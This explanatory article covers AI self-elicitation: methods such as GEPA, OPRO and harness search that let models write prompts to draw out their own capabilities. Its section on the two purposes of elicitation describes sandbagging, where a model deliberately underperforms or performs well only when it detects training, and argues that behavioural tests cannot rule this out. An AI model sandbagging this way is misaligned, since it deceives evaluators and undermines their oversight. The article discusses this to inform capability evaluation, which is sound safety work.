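# Letting an AI model write the prompts that elicit its own capabilities

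## What elicitation is, and what changes when the model does it itself

In AI testing, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test language models for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how to safeguard it, but they depend on how the tester asks. A model may fail a problem presented on its own, yet solve it when told to work in steps or allowed to run code. An ability that a model already has with its present weights (the numbers set during training) but does not show under ordinary prompting is usually called a latent ability.

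People used to do nearly all of this work by hand. Models now do a growing share of it, writing the prompts, the programs around them and the test questions. When the model under test does this work itself, the practice is self-elicitation.

The simplest way to elicit a capability is to reword the prompt, for instance by asking the model to plan before it answers. An evaluator can also put a few worked examples before the question, or draw several answers and keep the best. A more involved method is to build a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent that can act over many steps. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that much of the literature calls a harness a "scaffold" or even an "agent". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security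 Institute (UK AISI), compares the gains from such techniques to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

Fine-tuning, which means additional training on examples of the task, goes further still because it changes the model's weights. But enough training teaches an ability instead of uncovering one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a developer who trains a model to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success would reveal little about what the model could do before the training.

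### Why a score is a lower bound

Let S(p) be a model's average score on some kind of task under set-up p, where a set-up is a choice of prompt, examples and harness. The evaluator tries a limited collection T of set-ups and reports the best score found. The quantity wanted is the best score over the collection P of all possible set-ups. Since T is part of P,

max { S(p) : p ∈ T } ≤ max { S(p) : p ∈ P }.

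Suppose a model scores 41% when simply asked, and two rewritten prompts raise that to 48% and 55%. The evaluator reports 55%. Suppose also that the best possible prompt, which nobody has tried, would raise the score to 70%. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets when simply asked and the best score it can reach, so here it is 29 points. The evaluator has found 14 of those points and can't tell that another 15 remain. Further search can raise the score but can't show that it is the maximum, because there are too many prompts to try them all. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) formulates the search for a better harness in the same way, holding the model fixed and varying the harness to maximise the expected score.

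The inequality applies to true averages, but a real test only estimates them from a finite number of questions. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 59% by chance, with no improvement in the model. Careful studies therefore hold out some tasks from the search for a prompt or harness and use them only for the final score. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, uses 60 training tasks from each of five benchmarks for the search and 29 to 100 others for the final score. Without this separation, the "lower bound" may be higher than what the model can do.

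The effort evaluators put into elicitation varies a good deal, even within one study. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, estimated several models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks of development on each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the others in the same harness with at most minor changes. The paper therefore treats its numbers as reasonable lower bounds. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do, with no account of how anyone elicited it, is only a claim about a testing configuration.

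### Whether better models need less of it

One might expect the problem to fade. A sufficiently capable model should understand a plain request and organise its own work, and the choice of harness would then hardly matter. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, wrote that prediction down before collecting any data and then tested it. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models, all current in spring 2026, attempted 53 questions at its easiest level and 86 at the next, three times each, in three harnesses that a person had written:

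- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model thinks, uses a tool, looks at the result and continues.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model drafts a plan, carries it out with tools, and then checks the answer and sends it back if it finds fault.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and a fresh prompt hands that plan over for execution.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
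|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

*Accuracy in percent on GAIA Level 2, leaving out attempts that a software fault on the provider's side spoiled.*

The prediction held within Anthropic's family of models on the easier questions, where the spread between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the largest. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the widest spread of all. An evaluator who ran only ReAct would have put Opus at 56%, no better than Sonnet and well behind Gemini, but Opus reached 84% with the planner-actor-rater harness.

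Some of that 28-point difference comes from tools rather than from planning or rating. The ReAct harness had a web browser instead of a search function, and it had no text editor. Opus's scores differed by only about one point between the two harnesses with identical tools. Haiku's still differed by 26 points and Gemini's by 11, in opposite directions, so no harness suited every model. The difference in tools matters little for the lower-bound argument, because tools are part of the harness, but it means that the whole gain can't be credited to a better division of labour. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have given an external planner more room to help. Counting the spoiled attempts as failures shrinks the Opus gap to 14 points, which is still a large error in a capability measurement.

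Other tests found much smaller differences. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two heavily engineered commercial coding harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise reports pass rates differing by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, though the tokens used per solved task differed by up to forty times.

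The size of the gap thus depends heavily on the tasks. Hardy and colleagues examined 22 agent benchmarks and measured how similarly two harnesses rank models on the same tasks, finding values from 0.151 to 0.852 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score, so two equal scores need not reflect the same abilities. It seems that the gap has persisted as models improved and that its size can't be predicted from a model's general strength. Someone has to search separately for each model and task, which is a good part of the appeal of handing the search to a model.

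### Who does what

Elicitation involves four roles, and a model can fill any of them. The solver attempts the tasks. The proposer writes or revises prompts or harnesses for the solver, usually after reading records of earlier attempts. The task writer invents the test questions. The judge scores the answers when no program or answer key does. In a conventional evaluation, the model is only the solver, and people or ordinary software do the rest.

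Published systems assign these jobs differently. In the most self-contained arrangement, one model does everything, including writing the questions and grading its own answers. More often, a second copy of the same model acts as proposer in a new session, with no memory of the solver's session beyond what is in the files. In Xu's experiment, for example, a frozen model (one whose weights do not change) solves a batch of tasks. The same model then starts a new session in the same harness, reads the complete records and edits the harness code. The graders come from the benchmarks. *Self-Harness* (2026) also uses a single fixed model as solver and proposer, and keeps the evaluator out of the model's reach.

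In a different arrangement that often goes under the same heading, a stronger model writes the harness for a weaker one. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the proposer is Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, while the solver varies by domain. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ranks proposers by fixing the solver and measuring how much of the possible improvement over its starting score each proposer achieves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best harness that stronger models built for GPT-5.4-mini raised its scores above those of the full GPT-5.4, run without a harness, on all four benchmarks tested.

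That result is impressive, but it measures what the builder and the small model achieve together. The help worked less well where the builder could not turn the necessary reasoning into fixed program steps, which suggests that some of the reasoning behind the higher scores had moved from the small model into the code. Xu makes the related point that harness improvements often help weaker models more, so it is not surprising that a strong model can build a good harness for a weak one. It is less obvious whether a model can improve on its own unaided performance.

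Self-elicitation in the strict sense therefore covers one model in every role and a second copy in a fresh session, since in both cases the same weights produce the prompts and are tested. It excludes the stronger helper. The collection T of set-ups tried now depends on the model, so its ability affects the result both in solving the tasks and in choosing which prompts to try. A poor score may reflect weakness at either. Computing time also replaces work that took METR's engineers weeks per model.

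### Two purposes

So far elicitation has produced lower bounds. People who must decide whether a model is safe to release want an upper bound on how bad the outcome could be. The Redwood Research essay defines elicitation as a procedure for obtaining that upper bound for a particular model in a particular deployment. The two views are compatible because the upper bound rests on an extra assumption, that whoever did the eliciting was at least as good at it as whatever the evaluator fears. The essay distinguishes two things an evaluator might fear.

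One opponent is an outsider who prompts, equips or retrains the model to do harm. The evaluators stand in for this person in what the essay calls human-bounding elicitation. Whether they have done enough depends mostly on how their labour and skill compare with the outsider's. In the essay's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and is probably more skilled. The comparison breaks down if the opponent is the whole research community, working for years on a model whose weights anyone can download. While the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. The developer loses that control after an open release, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that the elicitation testing has to happen before then. Self-elicitation suits human-bounding evaluations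 because an outsider with access to the model can also ask it to write the prompts.

The other danger comes from the model itself. Generalization-bounding elicitation tries to bound what a model might do later, when something in deployment brings out behaviour that the evaluation did not. The worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI as calling for elicitation that both matches the capabilities of likely misusers and minimises deception by the model.

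Bounding the model is harder, partly because counting contractors no longer settles the question. Better prompts help a model that has misunderstood the task or organised its work badly, but they may not help one that understands the task and is holding back. Training is more powerful, but it needs examples on which the model also holds back. The Redwood essay imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training won't correct the underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) raises the possibility of a model that performs well whenever it detects that it might be in training and sandbags otherwise.

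Elicitation also has a limit in principle, because no evaluation of behaviour alone can distinguish a weak model from a strong one that imitates it exactly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves this by treating both the model and its evaluator as observers that can tell some inputs apart and not others. A model that can tell two inputs apart can still answer both alike, which is all a model that can't tell them apart can do. Similarly, someone with normal sight can fake colour-blindness on a test, but a colour-blind person cannot fake normal sight. The proof assumes that the strong model can compute any imitation, and real concealment may be clumsier and leave traces. Mahran still concludes that a safety case resting only on behaviour has to assume the model's cooperation to argue that an ability is absent.

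Self-elicitation requires the model's cooperation both as proposer, writing the prompts, and as solver, answering them. When the concern is an outside attacker, mediocre prompts only leave a loose lower bound on the model's capability, which a human expert or another model can tighten. But a model that is holding back as solver can also hold back as proposer, and its evaluator would then see only a long search that found nothing better.

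## How a model searches for a better prompt

We assume for now that the model cooperates. The simplest kind of self-elicitation is to describe the task and ask the model once for a prompt, without letting it see how the prompt performs. Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques*, tested something close to this on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each task's description, along with a few standard techniques suited to that type of task, such as playing an expert or reasoning in steps, and wrote a prompt. A weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used the prompt to answer the questions, so this was help from a stronger model rather than strict self-elicitation.

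Average accuracy rose from 23.9% with the benchmark's own prompts to 28.0% with the new ones. Most of the gain came from object counting, which rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. Without that task, the average gain is only about 1.5 points. The new prompt did worse on ten of the 23 tasks, including one about geometric shapes, where accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.6%.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. They had it repeatedly revise a one-line prompt without showing it any data. Asking it to reword the prompt without changing the meaning did not help, but asking it to improve the prompt did help on graduate-level science questions and on arithmetic with made-up operators, though not on logic puzzles about who is lying.

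A proposer that writes a prompt without seeing the solver's attempts can include advice that is useful on almost any task, and it can clarify a vague task description. But it has no information about which mistakes the solver makes on this particular task. The solver may run out of space before it reaches an answer, or stop too early. The only way to tell whether the new prompt beats the old one is to run both.

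### The search loop

Most later methods repeat the same few steps. They need a starting prompt, a way to score answers and a budget of runs. Careful researchers set aside held-out tasks and split the rest into training tasks, which the proposer learns from, and validation tasks, which are used only to choose between prompts.

1. Propose: the proposer writes one or more new prompts, using the starting prompt and whatever the loop has stored so far.
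2. Run: the solver attempts a small batch of training tasks under each new prompt.
3. Score: a program, an answer key or a judge marks the answers.
4. Feed back: the loop stores the scores, and often the failed answers or the solver's reasoning, for the proposer to read.
5. Select: promising prompts run on the validation tasks, and the loop keeps some and drops the rest.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until the budget runs out.
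7. Test: the prompt with the best validation score runs on the held-out tasks, and the evaluator reports that score.

The solver's weights stay fixed throughout, and the result is still a lower bound. Methods differ mainly in what the proposer reads at step 4 and in which prompts remain after step 5.

### From sampled instructions to joint search

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a model a few pairs of inputs and outputs and has it generate many instructions that could have produced them. It tests each instruction on a small random subset of the training tasks, drops the low scorers, and tests the rest on more tasks. On each of 24 simple language tasks, APE beat an earlier method that lacked this search and selection. Further rounds, in which the model wrote variants of the best instructions,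 raised the average quality of the pool but seldom the top score.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which, unlike APE, shows the proposer how its earlier prompts scored. OPRO lists those prompts with their training accuracy, from worst to best, adds a few sample tasks and asks for a better prompt. Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 34.0% of a set of school mathematics problems with no instruction and 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step". It solved 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", a prompt found by an instruction-tuned version of the same model. When PaLM 2-L proposed its own prompts, it reached 79.9% with "Break this down." The best prompt from GPT-4 scored 74.5%, lower than the best from either version of PaLM 2-L.

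A score can show that a prompt is bad but not why. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the proposer criticise the prompt in words. Its method, ProTeGi, shows the proposer four of the solver's errors at a time and asks what in the prompt could have caused them. The proposer then edits the prompt to fix each problem it named. The paper calls these criticisms "gradients", after the quantities that determine which way a training algorithm adjusts each weight. ProTeGi keeps the four best prompts after each step (a beam search) and tests the more promising prompts on more questions. On four classification tasks, it improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. TextGrad (2024) extends the analogy to systems with several model calls by passing criticism back from the final answer, through each intermediate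 output, to the prompts that produced them.

When a system makes several model calls, usually only the final answer has a score, so it is hard to tell which call was at fault. DSPy, a programming framework for such systems, runs the whole program on training tasks and, when the final answer scores well, keeps the inputs and outputs of every call as worked examples. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, added MIPRO, which chooses instructions and examples jointly. A program with two calls, ten candidate instructions and ten sets of examples for each call allows 10,000 combinations. MIPRO scores some of them on small batches and fits a statistical model that predicts which of the others are worth trying. With Llama 3 8B, it beat the baseline methods on five of seven programs. Its weakness is that the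 candidates are fixed at the start, so it can use the results to choose among them but not to improve their wording.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites prompts throughout the search and gives the proposer much more to read. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that nearly everything a language-model system does produces text, including the solver's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' replies. Scoring often produces text too, such as a compiler's error message, before reducing it to a number. Reinforcement learning usually discards all of this text and keeps only the number.

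GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original system, whose prompts are simple. It splits the training data into feedback tasks, which the proposer learns from, and validation tasks, which only supply scores. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks one candidate from the pool, by a rule explained below, and one of its prompts to work on, taking the prompts in turn.
2. The candidate runs on a small batch of feedback tasks, and GEPA records the full trace, the score and any written feedback.
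3. The proposer reads the current prompt and these records, works out what went wrong or right, and writes a new version of the prompt. GEPA calls this a mutation.
4. The new version runs on the same batch. If its score is no better, GEPA discards it.
5. If the score is better, the new candidate joins the pool and runs on all the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation tasks. An optional step, Merge, combines two candidates from different lines of descent by taking the better version of each prompt.

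The resulting prompts are long and specific. One system answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The starting prompt for its second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second should search for the region.

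Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
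| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

*Test scores with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every benchmark.*

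GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six benchmarks with a fraction of the runs. The exception was AIME, where training the weights worked better. Most of GEPA's runs went into validation, and the proposer learned from between 79 and 737 runs before GEPA reached its best result. The gains were 17 to 20 points on the two benchmarks that involve searching documents, but less than 2 on IFBench.

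With GPT-4.1 mini, the average rose from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. Prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, more than the gain from either of those methods when applied to GPT-4.1 mini directly. Much of what the search finds therefore seems to be good advice about the task rather than something that works only for one model.

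The search can also look for prompts that make a model do worse. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded the proposer for lowering GPT-5 mini's score, but still required the prompt to contain everything needed to do the task. The winning prompt mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, largely because the model ended most responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. An evaluator who had only that prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-5 mini's mathematical ability.

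### Why GEPA keeps a prompt with a poor average

GEPA chooses the next candidate by sampling from a Pareto front rather than taking the prompt with the best average score. The front excludes a prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GEPA also requires a prompt to have the best score, alone or tied, on at least one task.

A search might compare three candidate prompts for arithmetic word problems on four validation tasks. Prompt A tells the solver to work in steps. Prompt B is a rewording of A. Prompt C tells the solver to convert all quantities to the same unit first, which is essential for task 4, where miles and kilometres are mixed, but only adds length on the other tasks. The scores are invented for this example and run from 0 to 1.

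| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

A search that follows the best average revises only prompt A. A two-prompt beam search keeps A and B, which are nearly the same, and throws out C.

GEPA compares the prompts on each task separately. A has the best score on tasks 1 and 3, A and B tie for best on task 2, and C is best on task 4. GEPA removes B because A matches it on the only task where B leads. It then samples between A and C in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. A leads three and C leads one, so C has a 25% chance of being the next prompt to improve, even though it has the worst average of the three.

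Suppose GEPA draws C. The proposer reads C's failures on a few feedback tasks, sees the solver converting units that already match, and rewrites the prompt to convert only when the units differ. The new prompt, D, scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.775. It beats A overall and dominates C, so C leaves the front. A search that kept only A would have had to find the point about units from scratch. Taking the best score on each task in the original table gives an average of 0.825, which is roughly the best average to expect from a prompt that combines the strengths of A and C.

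Agrawal and colleagues changed only this selection rule in a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Always trying to improve the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, beam search by 5.1, and the Pareto rule by 12.4. In the example they plot, the search using the best-candidate rule found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it.

### What the proposer should read

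These gains may not come from the proposer learning from the solver's mistakes. Melcer and colleagues ran a loop in the style of ProTeGi and TextGrad on three benchmarks and replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. If the feedback worked like a gradient, the prompts should have become much worse, but performance did not fall significantly on any benchmark. Leaving the answers out altogether hurt performance only on the puzzles about liars. With 30 trials per condition, the main tests had a good chance of detecting a large effect but could have missed a smaller one.

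Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly finds general instructions, such as reasoning in steps or being brief enough to finish, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. A proposer can infer such advice from a failed answer even if the answer key is wrong.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the proposer's evidence more finely. They used a search similar to GEPA's, with Qwen3.5-9B as both solver and proposer. Some versions showed the proposer only failures, some a mix of failures and successes, and some no examples.

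| What the proposer sees | Average gain, five benchmarks | Average gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Failures and successes, balanced | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Examples in every other round | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| No examples, but new prompts must pass a small test | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Examples drawn at random | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No examples and no small test | 1.4 | 0.0 |

*Test gains in percentage points over the starting prompt. The last column follows from the scores on the other four benchmarks.*

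Showing only failures scored best overall because of LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, it did worse than several alternatives. The LiveBench-Math gain could have come partly from making the solver more concise, since answers that ran past the length limit counted as wrong. Each figure comes from a single search per benchmark, so the order of the middle rows could easily change if the searches were repeated.

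In the bottom rows of the table, a proposer that saw no examples gained almost nothing when its first suggestion went straight to validation. When it wrote several prompts and the loop tried them on a few tasks before validation, it did better than a proposer that read random examples. Testing made up for much of what the proposer did not know. Asking the model to choose between candidates by reading them was a poor substitute for running them. This method gained 2.2 points on average, and the search kept the starting prompt on three of the five benchmarks.

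### How many training tasks help

In ordinary machine learning, more training data rarely hurts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show why it can hurt a search for prompts. Suppose N prompts each produce M answers to one task, and let pₙ be the true success rate under prompt n, with p̄ the average of these rates. The measured scores will differ from one another for two reasons, and their expected variance is the sum of two terms:

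(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The left-hand term is noise from sampling a limited number of answers, and the right-hand term is the signal, the real differences between prompts. If two prompts have true success rates of 40% and 60% and each gets one answer, the noise is 0.12 and the signal is 0.01, so the better prompt will often score no higher than the other. With 48 answers from each, the noise falls to 0.0025 and the difference becomes fairly clear.

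Adding tasks also reduces the noise, but it can shrink the differences between prompts' average scores too. If one prompt solves task 1 80% of the time and task 2 20% of the time, and another prompt does the opposite, both average 50%, so their averages don't distinguish them. GEPA keeps both prompts on its Pareto front. Gao and colleagues instead choose the tasks on which the candidate prompts' scores differ most.

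The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a fixed solver and trained a second copy with reinforcement learning to propose prompts. Training on all 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition barely changed the score on the 2025 problems, which went from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two well-chosen problems raised it to 54.0%, and a different pair gave 50.1%. Training on a single problem gave 47.8% in one case and 45.0%, below the starting score, in another. GEPA, given the same problems, ended at 46.9%, and its prompt contained advice about a specific type of geometry problem that appeared to come from the training set.

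Choosing the two problems takes a lot of compute, because it requires many answers to every problem under every candidate prompt. The paper's analysis used 128 answers per combination. With a smaller solver, Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair gained only 1.4 points.

The pattern reverses on IFBench, where the tasks are similar enough that a prompt that makes the model follow one formatting rule tends to help with others.

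| Training tasks | Gain on the training tasks | IFBench test score |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | – | 35.0 |
| 1 | 38 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 35.7 |
| 16 | 18 | 37.4 |
| 64 | 15 | 39.5 |

*Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in percentage points and percent.*

This is overfitting. When the search has fewer tasks to work with, its scores on those tasks rise more, but it improves less on new ones. An evaluator who reported only the training score would therefore rate the search highest when it had improved performance on new tasks the least.

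### When there is only one total score

Every method described so far except APE and OPRO reads individual answers, which aren't always available. A company may know only the share of users who finished a task under each prompt, and each measurement may take weeks. Lin, Letham and colleagues designed ReElicit for this setting (*Embedding by Elicitation*, 2026). Its search receives one number per prompt and can test only a few dozen prompts.

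ReElicit turns prompts into points in a space with few dimensions, so that standard statistical methods can be applied to them. A language model reads the prompts tried so far with their scores and proposes a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. It then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without seeing the scores. ReElicit repeats this with several sets of features and keeps the set that best predicts the scores. A statistical model fitted to these points estimates the score and its uncertainty elsewhere in the space, and picks new points that seem likely to score well or be informative. The language model writes a prompt for each new point, rates it on the same features and revises it if the ratings don't match the point. The features can change as new scores come in.

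Each search tested 30 prompts in six batches of five. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, so here too the help came from a stronger model. The experiments compared ReElicit with versions of APE, OPRO, TextGrad and an evolutionary method, all of which received only total scores. Across ten tasks, ReElicit was either the best method or statistically tied with the best. On Boolean expressions it scored 76.8%, while APE, the next best, scored 71.9%. On most other tasks its lead over the next method was under 2 points, and on general-knowledge questions APE had the higher average, 59.5% to 57.1%.

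Those scores come from the same questions that guided the search. They fairly compare how well each method searches, but they may overstate how well the final prompt would do on new questions. APE, which doesn't use its past results, did about as well overall as OPRO, which does. With so few measurements, a language model seems to gain little from a list of past scores unless something else does the statistical analysis. When Lin and colleagues replaced the statistical choice of points with random sampling, performance clearly dropped.

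### Noise, overfitting and searches that find nothing

Noise affects every selection in the loop. In Zhou and Cheng's search, a new prompt usually had to beat its parent on three tasks before going on to full validation. If each prompt solves half of all tasks, the new one will still win outright about 34% of the time. With five new prompts per round, treated as independent, the chance that at least one gets through by luck is about 88%. Such a small test saves money by removing clear failures, but passing it is weak evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence has to come from the larger validation set, which also becomes less reliable as more prompts compete on it.

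Validation gains can shrink or disappear on new tasks. Averaged over all nine versions of Zhou and Cheng's search, the score on graduate-level science questions rose by 4.9 points in validation but fell by 1.7 on the test. On IFBench, the gain was 10.7 points in validation and 2.9 on the test. Gains on the two mathematics benchmarks were larger on the test than in validation, so the gap also reflects how hard each set of tasks happened to be. Agrawal and colleagues found a larger drop with Qwen3 8B on IFBench, where adding the Merge step to GEPA produced a final prompt that scored 28.2% on the test, almost 9 points below the starting prompt. IFBench deliberately tests rules that do not appear in its training tasks, which makes it hard to generalise from those tasks to the test.

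Melcer and colleagues saw no such overfitting when they ran their loop for 100 steps on 30 training tasks. Scores on both training and test tasks levelled off after the first pass through the data. This fits their view that the loop finds general advice early and adds little afterward. It also fits Gao and colleagues' results, where overfitting was worst with one to four tasks and a proposer whose weights were changing.

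Held-out tasks can't catch every kind of false gain. In Melcer and colleagues' study, the best prompt for the liar puzzles said that these puzzles always have definite answers and that the solver should never settle for "unknown", though "unknown" is sometimes correct. The proposer had turned a judge's mistake about one puzzle into a rule. The rule still raised the score because the solver was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", and it would keep doing so on any held-out puzzles with the same mix of answers. An evaluator has to read the winning prompt to notice that part of the gain comes from this mix.

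Sometimes the search fails to improve on the starting prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) used GPT-4o mini both to solve the tasks and to propose new prompts, in a loop that learned from errors. Over six benchmarks with 200 test questions each, the plain starting prompts averaged 74.5%. The optimized prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, whether the search had 100, 200 or 300 examples. Putting the five most similar examples into the prompt worked better, at up to 78.3%. The loop ran for only three rounds, and the starting prompts already specified the output format, which is one of the easiest things for a search to fix.

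A flat result like this may mean that the starting prompt is already close to the best, or that the model lacks the ability. It may also mean that the loop missed a better prompt, because the proposer never wrote it or because noise hid it. The loop clearly missed one in Gao and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the search over all 30 problems found no improvement even though there was a prompt that scored 7 points higher on new problems.

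## When the model rewrites the program around itself

If an agent runs a command that prints three million characters and the harness passes on all of them, the output overflows the model's input limit. A better prompt won't help, but a few lines of code in the harness will fix the problem. Failures like this have led researchers to extend the search from prompts to whole harnesses.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide what a proposer can edit into four parts:

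- Context and state: what the model sees at each turn, what the harness stores as memory, and how it shortens old history as the conversation nears the input limit.
- Agent control: limits on the number of turns, retries, detection of repeated actions, and handing subtasks to other agents.
- Action interface: the tools, and how much of their output reaches the model.
- Verification and recovery: checks that run when the model tries to stop, such as a test suite whose failures go back to the model for repair.

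The model's weights and the scorer stay fixed. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) build this into their definition in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*. A new harness may change its own internal checks, but not the final scoring or the records behind it. They call the process "self-evolution" and use "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established. The distinction is useful because several of the searches described below ended with a worse harness.

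Only some failures justify changing the harness. Shah and Kathrotia suggest looking for a mismatch between what the model worked out and what happened. If the model identifies the right fix in its reasoning, or solves the task on at least one retry, but the run fails because a tool rejected the edit, the harness is at fault. If the tools work and every attempt gets the task itself wrong, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the proposer should leave the harness alone. This roughly separates latent ability from missing ability, though a single success in several tries may also be luck.

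*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a better harness correcting a small model's failures. Gemma 4 26B handled a company's budget requests with 75.0% accuracy in a generic harness. A separate optimizing agent gave it a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and code that blocks sending the same message twice. Accuracy rose to 98.3%, about the same as a frontier model's 97.3% in the generic harness.

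### The Meta-Harness loop

*Meta-Harness* (March 2026) has become the usual reference design. Its loop resembles the prompt searches of the previous section, but the proposer is a coding agent that can look through files:

1. Several existing harnesses run on the search tasks. Each gets a folder with its code, its scores and the complete records of its runs.
2. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools and works out why earlier harnesses failed.
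3. It writes one or more new harnesses, which may be small edits or full rewrites.
4. A quick check rejects any that do not meet the required interface.
5. The rest run on the search tasks with a frozen solver, and their folders join the collection.
6. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost go on to the final test.

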